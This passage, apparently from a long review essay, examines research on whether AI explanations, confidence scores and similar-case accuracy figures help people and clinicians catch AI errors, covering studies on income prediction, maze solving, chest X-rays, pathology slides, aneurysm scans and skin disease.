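This bears on the saliency maps that drift when a photograph is blurred. A small drift may do little harm, but a large one could leave users with no better idea of what the system is doing. The participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so users who see a badly drifted map may not realise that they have misunderstood. However, Baer and colleagues measured whether people could predict the AI, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

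### How often the system fails on similar cases

A developer can also tell people how reliable the AI is on cases like the current one, without explaining its reasoning. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people, who judged from details such as age, education and working hours whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right on about 80 per cent of new cases.

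To find out where it went wrong, the researchers trained one more decision tree on its mistakes:

1. They ran the forest on its own training data and marked each prediction as right or wrong.
2. They selected equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The forest was right about 90 per cent of this data, so a tree could otherwise have scored well by always expecting it to be right.
3. They trained the new tree to predict the marks from the same personal details. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, holds a group of similar people.
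4. For each leaf, they calculated a figure to show to users:

accuracy for similar people = people in the leaf whom the forest classified correctly ÷ all people in the leaf

The tree correctly predicted whether the forest was right only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip. One possible reason is that a forest partly memorises its training data, so its errors on that data may differ from its errors on new people.

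The tree had 517 branching points and leaves, and the researchers decided that showing someone's path through it would overwhelm users, so participants saw only the final percentage next to the AI's overall accuracy. They could learn from the percentage where the AI was less reliable, but not which details made the case difficult or why the AI struggled with them.

The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people in the main task. The researchers chose cases so that about half of its errors came with a falsely high figure. They compared five groups. The last three columns show how the odds of following the AI changed, relative to the group that saw only its answer. These values come from the paper's regression results, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

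| What participants saw | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.32* | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06* | 0.61* | 2.79* |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23* | 0.55* | 1.88* |

People clearly used the figures. When the AI was wrong, they followed it less if the figure was low, but if the figure was high they followed it more than people who had no figure. Across all of the AI's errors, neither kind of figure significantly changed how often people followed it. The better scores therefore came mainly from people accepting more right answers rather than catching more mistakes.

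The gains are also modest. Someone who followed every AI answer would have been right 80 per cent of the time, so the confidence group beat that strategy by about one decision in 40. The paper's significance tests compare each group with people who had no AI and were recruited separately. The gains over people who saw only the AI's answer were 3.5 percentage points for confidence and 2.5 for the similar-case figure. The standard error of each difference is about 1.7 points, so the first gain is borderline significant and the second is compatible with chance.

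The similar-case figure did no better than ordinary confidence on this task, but it might do better on poor photographs. In the fog study, fewer than half of one model's high-confidence answers were right when visibility was low. A tree trained on that model's errors, with measurements of fog or blur among its inputs, could give such pictures a low figure even when the model's confidence stayed high. The figure would still mislead people about photographs with flaws the developers never measured.

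### Practice in finding faults

Training might prepare people to use the information they receive. In *To Err Is AI!*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bharos (2022) tested a debugging exercise. Participants had to detect fake reviews with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its advice. In the exercise, they corrected the highlights and received feedback on their corrections. Bharos expected people who had seen both the advice and its explanation go wrong to judge each case more critically.

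The exercise did not help its 234 participants follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They just relied on the AI less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. The students who watched the camouflage aid make mistakes lost trust in a similar way. The correctly informed drivers in the cruise-control simulator knew when to expect a failure, not only that one could happen, and they grew more careful as they approached one.

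A more structured exercise was better at revealing faults. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted the after-action review, a method the US Army developed for learning from training sessions. Participants who knew strategy games well watched an AI play a version of StarCraft II. Every participant could see a full explanation of the AI's reasoning and was asked to find the faults in it. One group also followed a fixed routine. For each decision, they considered what should have happened, identified what did happen and why, and noted what they had learned. At the end, they drew lessons from the decisions as a whole.

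People who used the routine were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, and more of the faults they reported were real. Both groups had the same explanation, so the routine must have made the difference. An explanation may therefore contain evidence of a mistake that users miss. However, these participants were asked to look for faults, and the study did not test whether they later relied on the AI more sensibly. Someone using a captioning app to find out what is in a tin is unlikely to go through the routine after each caption, though a developer testing the app could.

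General knowledge of AI may help too, but the evidence is indirect. In the hotel study by Wazzan and colleagues, participants who gave a knowledgeable account of how reverse image search works identified hotels more accurately. They looked at the heatmaps less often than other participants and used them mainly to verify a match. However, the researchers judged this knowledge from a single written answer, and those who had it may have differed in other ways, such as patience or experience with search engines. The study did not teach anyone about AI, so it cannot show that teaching would reduce mistakes.

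### Whether an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argues that explanations fail in experiments because they rarely save people any work. To check an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for example, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question without the AI. Many people will accept the answer without checking it. On this view, over-reliance is a choice, and people will check more often if checking becomes easier or errors have worse consequences.

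A simple version of the trade-off is that checking is worthwhile when:

q × r × B > c

Here q is the chance that the AI is wrong, r is the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, B is the value of a right answer, and c is the time and effort that checking takes. This leaves out the risk that a person who checks will reject a right answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance, which matches earlier research. On harder mazes they did, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to read reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. The researchers varied both effort and pay, so this is good evidence that both affect over-reliance,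 at least for mazes.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify that the answer is correct, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. A maze is an exception because anyone can trace the proposed path and see whether it hits a wall, whereas no highlighted detail in a CV can confirm a suitability score.

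Several of the other results are consistent with this. The explanations helped people catch the AI's errors on book reviews, where most people could spot the errors themselves. A student can check a written argument more easily against the wording of an LSAT question than against a grid of shapes. In the apartment study, the warning about the odd layout made the relevant fact easy to notice, while the formula gave people more numbers to read.

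The LSAT results of Bansal and colleagues fit the theory less well, since the written arguments should have been just as easy to check and still led people to accept wrong answers. Those arguments may have been harder to refute, but the theory can be made to fit almost any result if researchers estimate the effort of checking only after they know the outcome. A fair test has to measure or set that effort in advance, as in the mazes. The job-applicant results also fit poorly, because participants had every CV in front of them and could check at least some of the evidence, yet the explanations made them accept more of the error.

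The percentages for similar people in the income study change q, the estimated chance of an error, and so indicate which answers are worth checking, though they don't help anyone verify an answer. Fok distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it as a strategy. Someone who follows an answer with a figure of 95 per cent is using a sensible strategy if the figure is accurate, even when that answer turns out to be wrong. If the figure is falsely high, the strategy is just as reasonable from the user's point of view, and the fault lies with the system.

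An explanation of a caption gives a blind person with a tin of food almost nothing they can verify. They cannot see a highlighted label, and the app's reasons come from the same photograph as its mistake. To check the caption, they have to ask somebody else or open the tin. If the person they ask is always right, asking about a GPT-4.1 caption of a clear photograph is worthwhile when the trouble of asking is less than 1.5 per cent of the value of a right answer. For a flawed photograph, the limit is about 25 per cent. If the trouble falls between these limits, a reliable warning that the photograph is flawed changes what the blind person should do, even though it doesn't explain how the app reached its answer.

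## Whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong readings of medical images

A clinician who reads an X-ray with the help of AI can see the image, unlike a blind person who relies on an AI caption to identify a tin. The clinician often knows the patient's history and test results as well. If a heatmap shows that the system used the wrong part of the image, the clinician should be able to reject the answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

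### Misplaced heatmaps on chest X-rays

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states answered an online survey. Each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

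They assessed the first two patients alone, the next six with AI and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients, all the scores came from a model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate. For the other three, a fixed rule pushed up the score for one disease. Syfrah's *NCT06098950*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists three such rules, and each clinician met only one of them:

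- pneumonia always scored high if the patient was 80 or older
- heart failure always scored high if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
- COPD always scored high if the X-ray had gone through a "pre-processing filter"

The clinicians did not know which kind of score they were seeing. About half of them (226) also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap whenever a score was above 50. The researchers intended the heatmaps for the biased scores to reveal the fault. For the pneumonia rule, they used a model that had learned to estimate age, so its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs.

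AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy in each condition:

| Scores the clinicians saw | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline for everyone) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Standard AI scores improved clinicians' accuracy a little, and biased scores reduced it by much more. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points when the scores were biased, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even if this benefit is real, it offset only a fifth of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost without heatmaps. Heatmaps added a similar 1.5 points when the scores were standard, so there is little sign that clinicians used them to tell good scores from bad ones.

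The average probably understates the harm, because it covers all three judgements about a patient and only one of the three scores was biased. If clinicians judged the other two diseases as well as they did without AI, their accuracy on the disease with the biased score fell by about 3 × 11.3, or 34 points. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear, because clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have.

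Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice such obvious maps. One possible reason they did not is that two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased for some groups of patients. But the survey figure alone does not show that the informed third did any better.

### Whether a poor image triggered one of the errors

The COPD rule is the closest to an environmental error because it depended on the X-ray image instead of the patient. If the filter blurred the X-ray, this part of the study linked an AI error to a visible flaw in the input. But the registry entry does not specify what the filter did, so it could equally have changed the contrast or sharpened the edges.

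Even if the filter was a blur, the rule would differ from the errors on photographs of food tins, where the models lacked detail they needed. In Jabbour's study, the researchers fixed the score in advance for every X-ray with the filter, as if a system had learned a false association between filtered X-rays and COPD. The accuracy figures also combine all three rules, so they do not show the effect of the filter alone.

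A heatmap is a poor way to reveal a flaw such as blur or altered contrast, because it shows which parts of the image the system relied on, and these flaws usually affect the whole image. A short message that the X-ray is blurred and that COPD scores are unreliable on blurred X-rays would be more direct and easier to verify, since the clinician can see the blur.

### Why clinicians might dismiss a misplaced heatmap

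The clinicians may have noticed that the maps were misplaced but considered this unimportant, because heatmaps are often misplaced even when the diagnosis is right. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 British radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses. A neural network trained by the researchers judged whether each examination showed an abnormality, and a heatmap accompanied each image. In 66 of the 144 cases in which a radiographer saw an abnormality, the map marked none of the places the radiographer had identified. Yet the radiographers' most common verdict matched the network's on 26 of the 30 examinations.

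A map that is misplaced so often gives only a weak warning. Suppose that an AI system is wrong in 15 per cent of cases, and that its map is misplaced in 90 per cent of those but also in 45 per cent of the cases it gets right. These figures are invented, though the last is close to what the radiographers saw. When the map is misplaced, the chance that the answer is wrong is:

(0.15 × 0.90) ÷ (0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.45) = 0.26, or 26 per cent.

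This evidence should make a reader more suspicious of the answer, but a reader who rejected the answer on this evidence alone would still be wrong about three times out of four. The maps in Jabbour's study may have been a better guide, but the clinicians had only six patients from which to learn whether they were, and the registry entry does not mention any feedback.

Heatmaps may also do harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers up to three examinations each, drawn from a set of 21 from an Australian hospital. Participants judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one. Finally, they judged the whole examination after seeing the network's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence. The network had done well in the laboratory, but it was right about only 12 of the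 21 hospital examinations, and it was 99.3 per cent confident in one of its wrong answers.

| Readers | Network's diagnosis | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

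Working alone, both groups did better on the examinations that the network got wrong than on those it got right. They therefore had knowledge that could have corrected the network, but they did not always use it, especially the students. On the examinations that the network got wrong, the students' accuracy fell by about 10 points, compared with 4 for the radiographers. The differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant.

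On examinations that showed an injury or disease, the heatmaps significantly lowered accuracy for the two groups together, from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy rose to 72.4 per cent after participants saw the diagnosis, so a diagnosis seems to help more than a heatmap. However, participants judged single images in the first two stages and the whole examination in the last, so seeing all the images together could explain part of the rise. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone, and their accuracy without AI was barely better than guessing.

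Specialists reading more familiar material did not lose accuracy when shown an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map. The second increase amounts to about seven more correct answers in 875 readings and was not statistically significant. Because the map always came last, the increase could also be the result of looking at the scan again.

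The review also covers a study that compared explanations among 118 people without medical expertise. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which show how a picture would have to differ for the AI to change its answer, easier to understand, more satisfying and more trustworthy than two methods that mark important areas. As in the experiments with blurred pictures, though, such ratings are poor evidence of better decisions.

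### Poor images, lower trust and unchanged decisions

The 12 radiographers in the earlier study also rated image quality from 0 to 5. Rainey and colleagues added this question after people who tried out the survey complained that many of the X-rays were poor. The average rating was 3.1, and the four examinations on which the network's reading differed from the most common verdict all scored lower, from 2.0 to 3.0.

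The radiographers trusted the AI slightly less on images they considered lower in quality (Spearman's rho = 0.26, or about 7 per cent of the variation in the trust ranking). They also disagreed with its diagnosis somewhat more often on poorer images (rho = −0.27). Image quality was not significantly correlated with whether they would change their own diagnosis (rho = 0.09).

The study could hardly have detected an effect of image quality on whether radiographers changed their minds, because they rarely did. In 216 readings, they reported only twice that the AI had changed their mind, and 35 times that it might have. They had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and all were experts.

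The study cannot show whether lower trust on poor images was justified. The researchers had no independent diagnoses for these X-rays and treated the participants' most common answer as correct, so the network may have been right in some of the four disagreements. They had also removed the worst images beforehand. As with the grainy videos in Stall Catchers, lower trust makes sense only if the clinician reads poor images better than the AI does.

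### Badly cut slides and an ignored warning

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about poor material, because experts had established the diagnosis for every slide. Eight French pathologists, at least seven of them fully qualified, examined 115 slides of throat tissue, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. They had to classify each slide as normal tissue, one of two grades of precancerous change, or invasive cancer.

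The pathologists saw the AI's diagnosis, a heatmap they could switch on or off, and a confidence score with a label of "high" or "low". The software estimates a risk value for each of the four diagnoses and converts these values into probabilities, much as a language model does with its token scores. The confidence score is then:

confidence = highest probability − second-highest probability

If the software gives cancer a probability of 0.48 and advanced precancerous change 0.45, for example, the confidence is only 0.03. From a low score, the pathologist can see that the software rates two diagnoses as almost equally likely, but not why.

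The AI missed cancer on 6 of the 39 slides that showed it. All six had a low confidence score, and several had physical flaws, with tissue that the laboratory had cut at an angle on some and crushed tissue on another. One slide was unusual because the cancer lay beneath a normal surface. The physical flaws, like blur in a photograph, arise before anyone looks at the image. The confidence score worked better here than for most of the vision-language models in fog.

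Eight pathologists each read six slides on which the AI had missed cancer. They also missed it in 19 of the 48 readings, so they corrected the AI about 60 per cent of the time. Two of the less experienced pathologists accepted diagnoses of normal tissue or mild change despite the AI's low confidence scores. A specialist in head and neck tissue also accepted the AI's diagnosis on one slide, but it was advanced precancerous change, a less dangerous error for the patient. Another specialist rejected the AI's diagnosis of mild change and chose advanced change, which was closer to the truth but still wrong.

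The AI did not cause all 19 mistakes, since only five were cancers that the same pathologist had recognised without it. The paper's figures imply that the eight pathologists together missed about 54 cancers working alone and 35 with AI. The assistance prevented far more misses than it caused, but pathologists might have avoided some of the new misses by following the low-confidence warning.

After the warning, the pathologists could look harder at the slide, ask a colleague or request a new cut, but they could not tell from the score which would help. A message that the tissue was cut at an angle would have indicated a remedy, much as TrueImage's message about blur does.

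### How experience changes the effect of a false mark

The aneurysm program described earlier missed small aneurysms on noisy scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite error, in which the commercial program mdbrain marks a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm. The false marks were on vessel loops, branches and widened origins that resemble aneurysms, so poor image quality does not appear to have caused them.

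Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. Three were trainees with 6 to 12 months of brain imaging experience, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The readers rated each vessel from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often each group gave the falsely marked vessels a 1, and how many of the real aneurysms each group found.

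| Readers | Certain that the vessel was normal, without AI | With the false mark | Aneurysms found without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

The false marks strongly influenced the trainees, who also recommended follow-up MRI scans for these vessels 21 times instead of 9. The change among radiologists was not statistically significant, and the neuroradiologists rated the vessels much as before. Each group had three people, so one unusual reader could account for much of a difference, but the overall pattern fits other work. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists tended to favour even incorrect AI suggestions, though more experienced readers did so less.

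The trainees also gained the most, because the program led them to every real aneurysm. They took its marks seriously whether the marks were right or wrong, which is hard to avoid without the skill to tell them apart. The neuroradiologists gained little except speed, with their average reading time falling from about 154 to 118 seconds per scan.

The researchers may have increased the trainees' trust in the program. Before the first session, they showed every reader five examples in which it was correct and told them to look at its marks before the original images. These choices make the effect easier to detect, but a hospital could give its readers different examples and instructions.

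Clinicians who know that a mark is wrong may still act on it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A better explanation of the program's mistake would not remove that pressure.

When an AI misses a finding, the error is harder to catch because there is no mark or heatmap to question. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but many of their readers assumed that the program's makers had tuned it to miss very little. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer.

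### Lay users and doctors with the same kinds of explanation

Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study of skin disease that compared people with much wider differences in knowledge. Researchers gave primary care doctors and people without medical training an AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: similar pictures, a heatmap, or a plain-language account from a large language model.

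AI help made the lay users more accurate, mainly by helping them recognise harmless moles. But they improved largely by deferring to the AI. They deferred most when it gave written explanations, which they trusted whether the explanations were right or wrong and found more convincing when they were vague. These explanations also made lay users more confident in their wrong answers. As with the Stall Catchers players, the people who did worst alone were the most likely to follow the AI.

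Incorrect AI assistance did not mislead the doctors in the same way. They did best with the AI's prediction alone, and the written explanations helped them least. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's reasons with it, while lay users form their opinion from those reasons.

The comparison between lay users and doctors is imperfect because they had different tasks. Lay users decided whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors listed diseases that might explain a picture. A convincing explanation could sway someone more easily on a yes-or-no question than on an open one. Zewe also gives no accuracy figures or error rates for the AI, so the size of these effects is unclear.

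The doctors' resilience seems to conflict with Jabbour's results, in which hospital clinicians followed biased scores. But those clinicians had difficult cases, and even without AI they were wrong in 27 per cent of their judgements. Doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis from a skin image have more reason to resist the AI. Experience probably protects clinicians by giving them knowledge relevant to the case, so a senior clinician could still be vulnerable on an unfamiliar kind of image.

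The skin study also found that users deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis, and the researchers suggest asking users for their opinion before showing them the AI's. The other studies are compatible with this finding. The 12 radiographers judged the images first and almost never changed their minds, while the trainees in the aneurysm study saw the marks first and followed many of them. But those groups also differed in experience, so comparing them doesn't show how much the order mattered. Asking for a first opinion could also take away much of the time that the program saves.

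### How often the AI was wrong

Most of these experiments used a real AI system, but its errors were more common than in a product that hospitals would have good reason to buy.

| Study | Source of the AI's answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | A trained model, with fixed rules for the biased scores | One biased score for each of 3 patients out of 6 |
| Rainey and colleagues, 2024 | A network trained for research | Differed from readers on 4 of 30 examinations |
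| Rainey and colleagues, 2025 | A network trained for research | 9 of 21 examinations |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | A model trained for research | Missed 6 of 39 cancers |
| Kim and colleagues | A commercial program | False marks on 10 of 20 scans |

Researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond to them. A large harm in such a test does not mean that the same AI would harm patients overall, because in practice the errors may be rare and the benefits frequent. A fixed share of errors also says little unless it is clear what the share refers to. For aneurysms, Kim and colleagues assume that 2 per cent of people have one, that a program finds 91.2 per cent of them, and that it raises a false alarm on 16.5 per cent of normal scans. The share of alarms that are correct is then:

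(0.02 × 0.912) ÷ (0.02 × 0.912 + 0.98 × 0.165) = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

The paper gives 11.3 per cent, apparently because it divides the correct alarms by the false ones instead of by all alarms. Either way, about nine in ten alarms would be false, although most scans would have no alarm at all. Radiologists who used the program every day might therefore learn to dismiss its alarms, including some of the correct ones. An experiment that opens with five correct marks cannot show how daily use would change their responses.

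Learning also requires feedback, and none of these reports describes telling readers whether their answers were right. In the 2025 radiography study, average trust still fell over the session, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Participants had presumably noticed that the network disagreed with them, but without the correct diagnoses they could not tell whether they or the network had been wrong, or on what kind of image. In a hospital, feedback may take months, for example until a follow-up scan, or may never reach the person who read the first scan.

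Clinicians at work also face pressures that these tests left out. Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial on Jabbour's study that AuntMinnieEurope quotes, expect time pressure to make automation bias worse. Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied, which may make them more careful than usual.

The best evidence on overall benefit comes from breast screening. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two people. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

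This result is compatible with the reader experiments, because an AI that is usually right can improve overall results even if readers accept some of its mistakes. The trial supports using that system in that screening programme, but its overall results do not show how often radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong, or whether an explanation helped them do so.

### Teaching clinicians about an AI's limits

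Two-thirds of the clinicians in Jabbour's study had not known that AI could be biased, so general education about AI might help. But in a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's erroneous advice. The description suggests that every physician in the trial had this training. If so, the trial could not show whether they did better than untrained physicians would have.

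A warning can work in simpler conditions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which warnings about AI error reduced how far people took on the AI's bias. The experiments used an invented disease, invented tissue samples and a fictitious AI so that participants could not draw on medical knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers also tested whether presenting the AI's accuracy differently changed how people interpreted it. The task was more like learning shapes, as Marvin's users had to, than working in a hospital, and doctors may respond differently when they have their own view of a case.

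General warnings also share a weakness with the debugging exercise for fake reviews, after which people simply relied on the AI less. A radiologist who hears that AI can be biased does not know which scans to doubt. If the trainees in the aneurysm study relied on the program less on every scan, they could miss some of the real aneurysms it helped them find.

Instruction about one product could be much more specific. Users of the program that Goelz and colleagues tested could learn the dose below which it became inconsistent. Users of the pathology model could learn that it missed cancers on slides with tissue cut at an angle and that its confidence was low on all of them. The correctly informed drivers in the cruise-control simulator had this kind of knowledge and used it.

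The experiments above did not test such instruction. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing the opposite, because they introduced their program using only its successes. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues gave their pathologists a video tutorial and a written guide to the viewing platform. They conclude that pathologists need education in how to use confidence scores, but their study did not compare pathologists with and without such education.

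A trial could randomly assign radiologists to learn how the program works in general, to hear a general warning, or to learn the exact conditions under which it fails. All of them would read the same scans, some made under those conditions and some not. If learning the exact conditions helps, the recovery rate should rise on scans made under those conditions, and under-reliance should stay the same on the rest. The researchers would need to repeat the test months later, because the drivers who read about a limit but never encountered it tended to forget it.

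They would also need to measure how well the radiologists read without AI. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which the share of unassisted examinations where doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using AI routinely to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigned groups, so something other than AI may explain the decline. If AI did cause it, regular use could weaken the skill that experienced clinicians rely on to catch the AI's errors. Knowing when the AI fails would then be less useful to a clinician who could no longer find the right answer without it.
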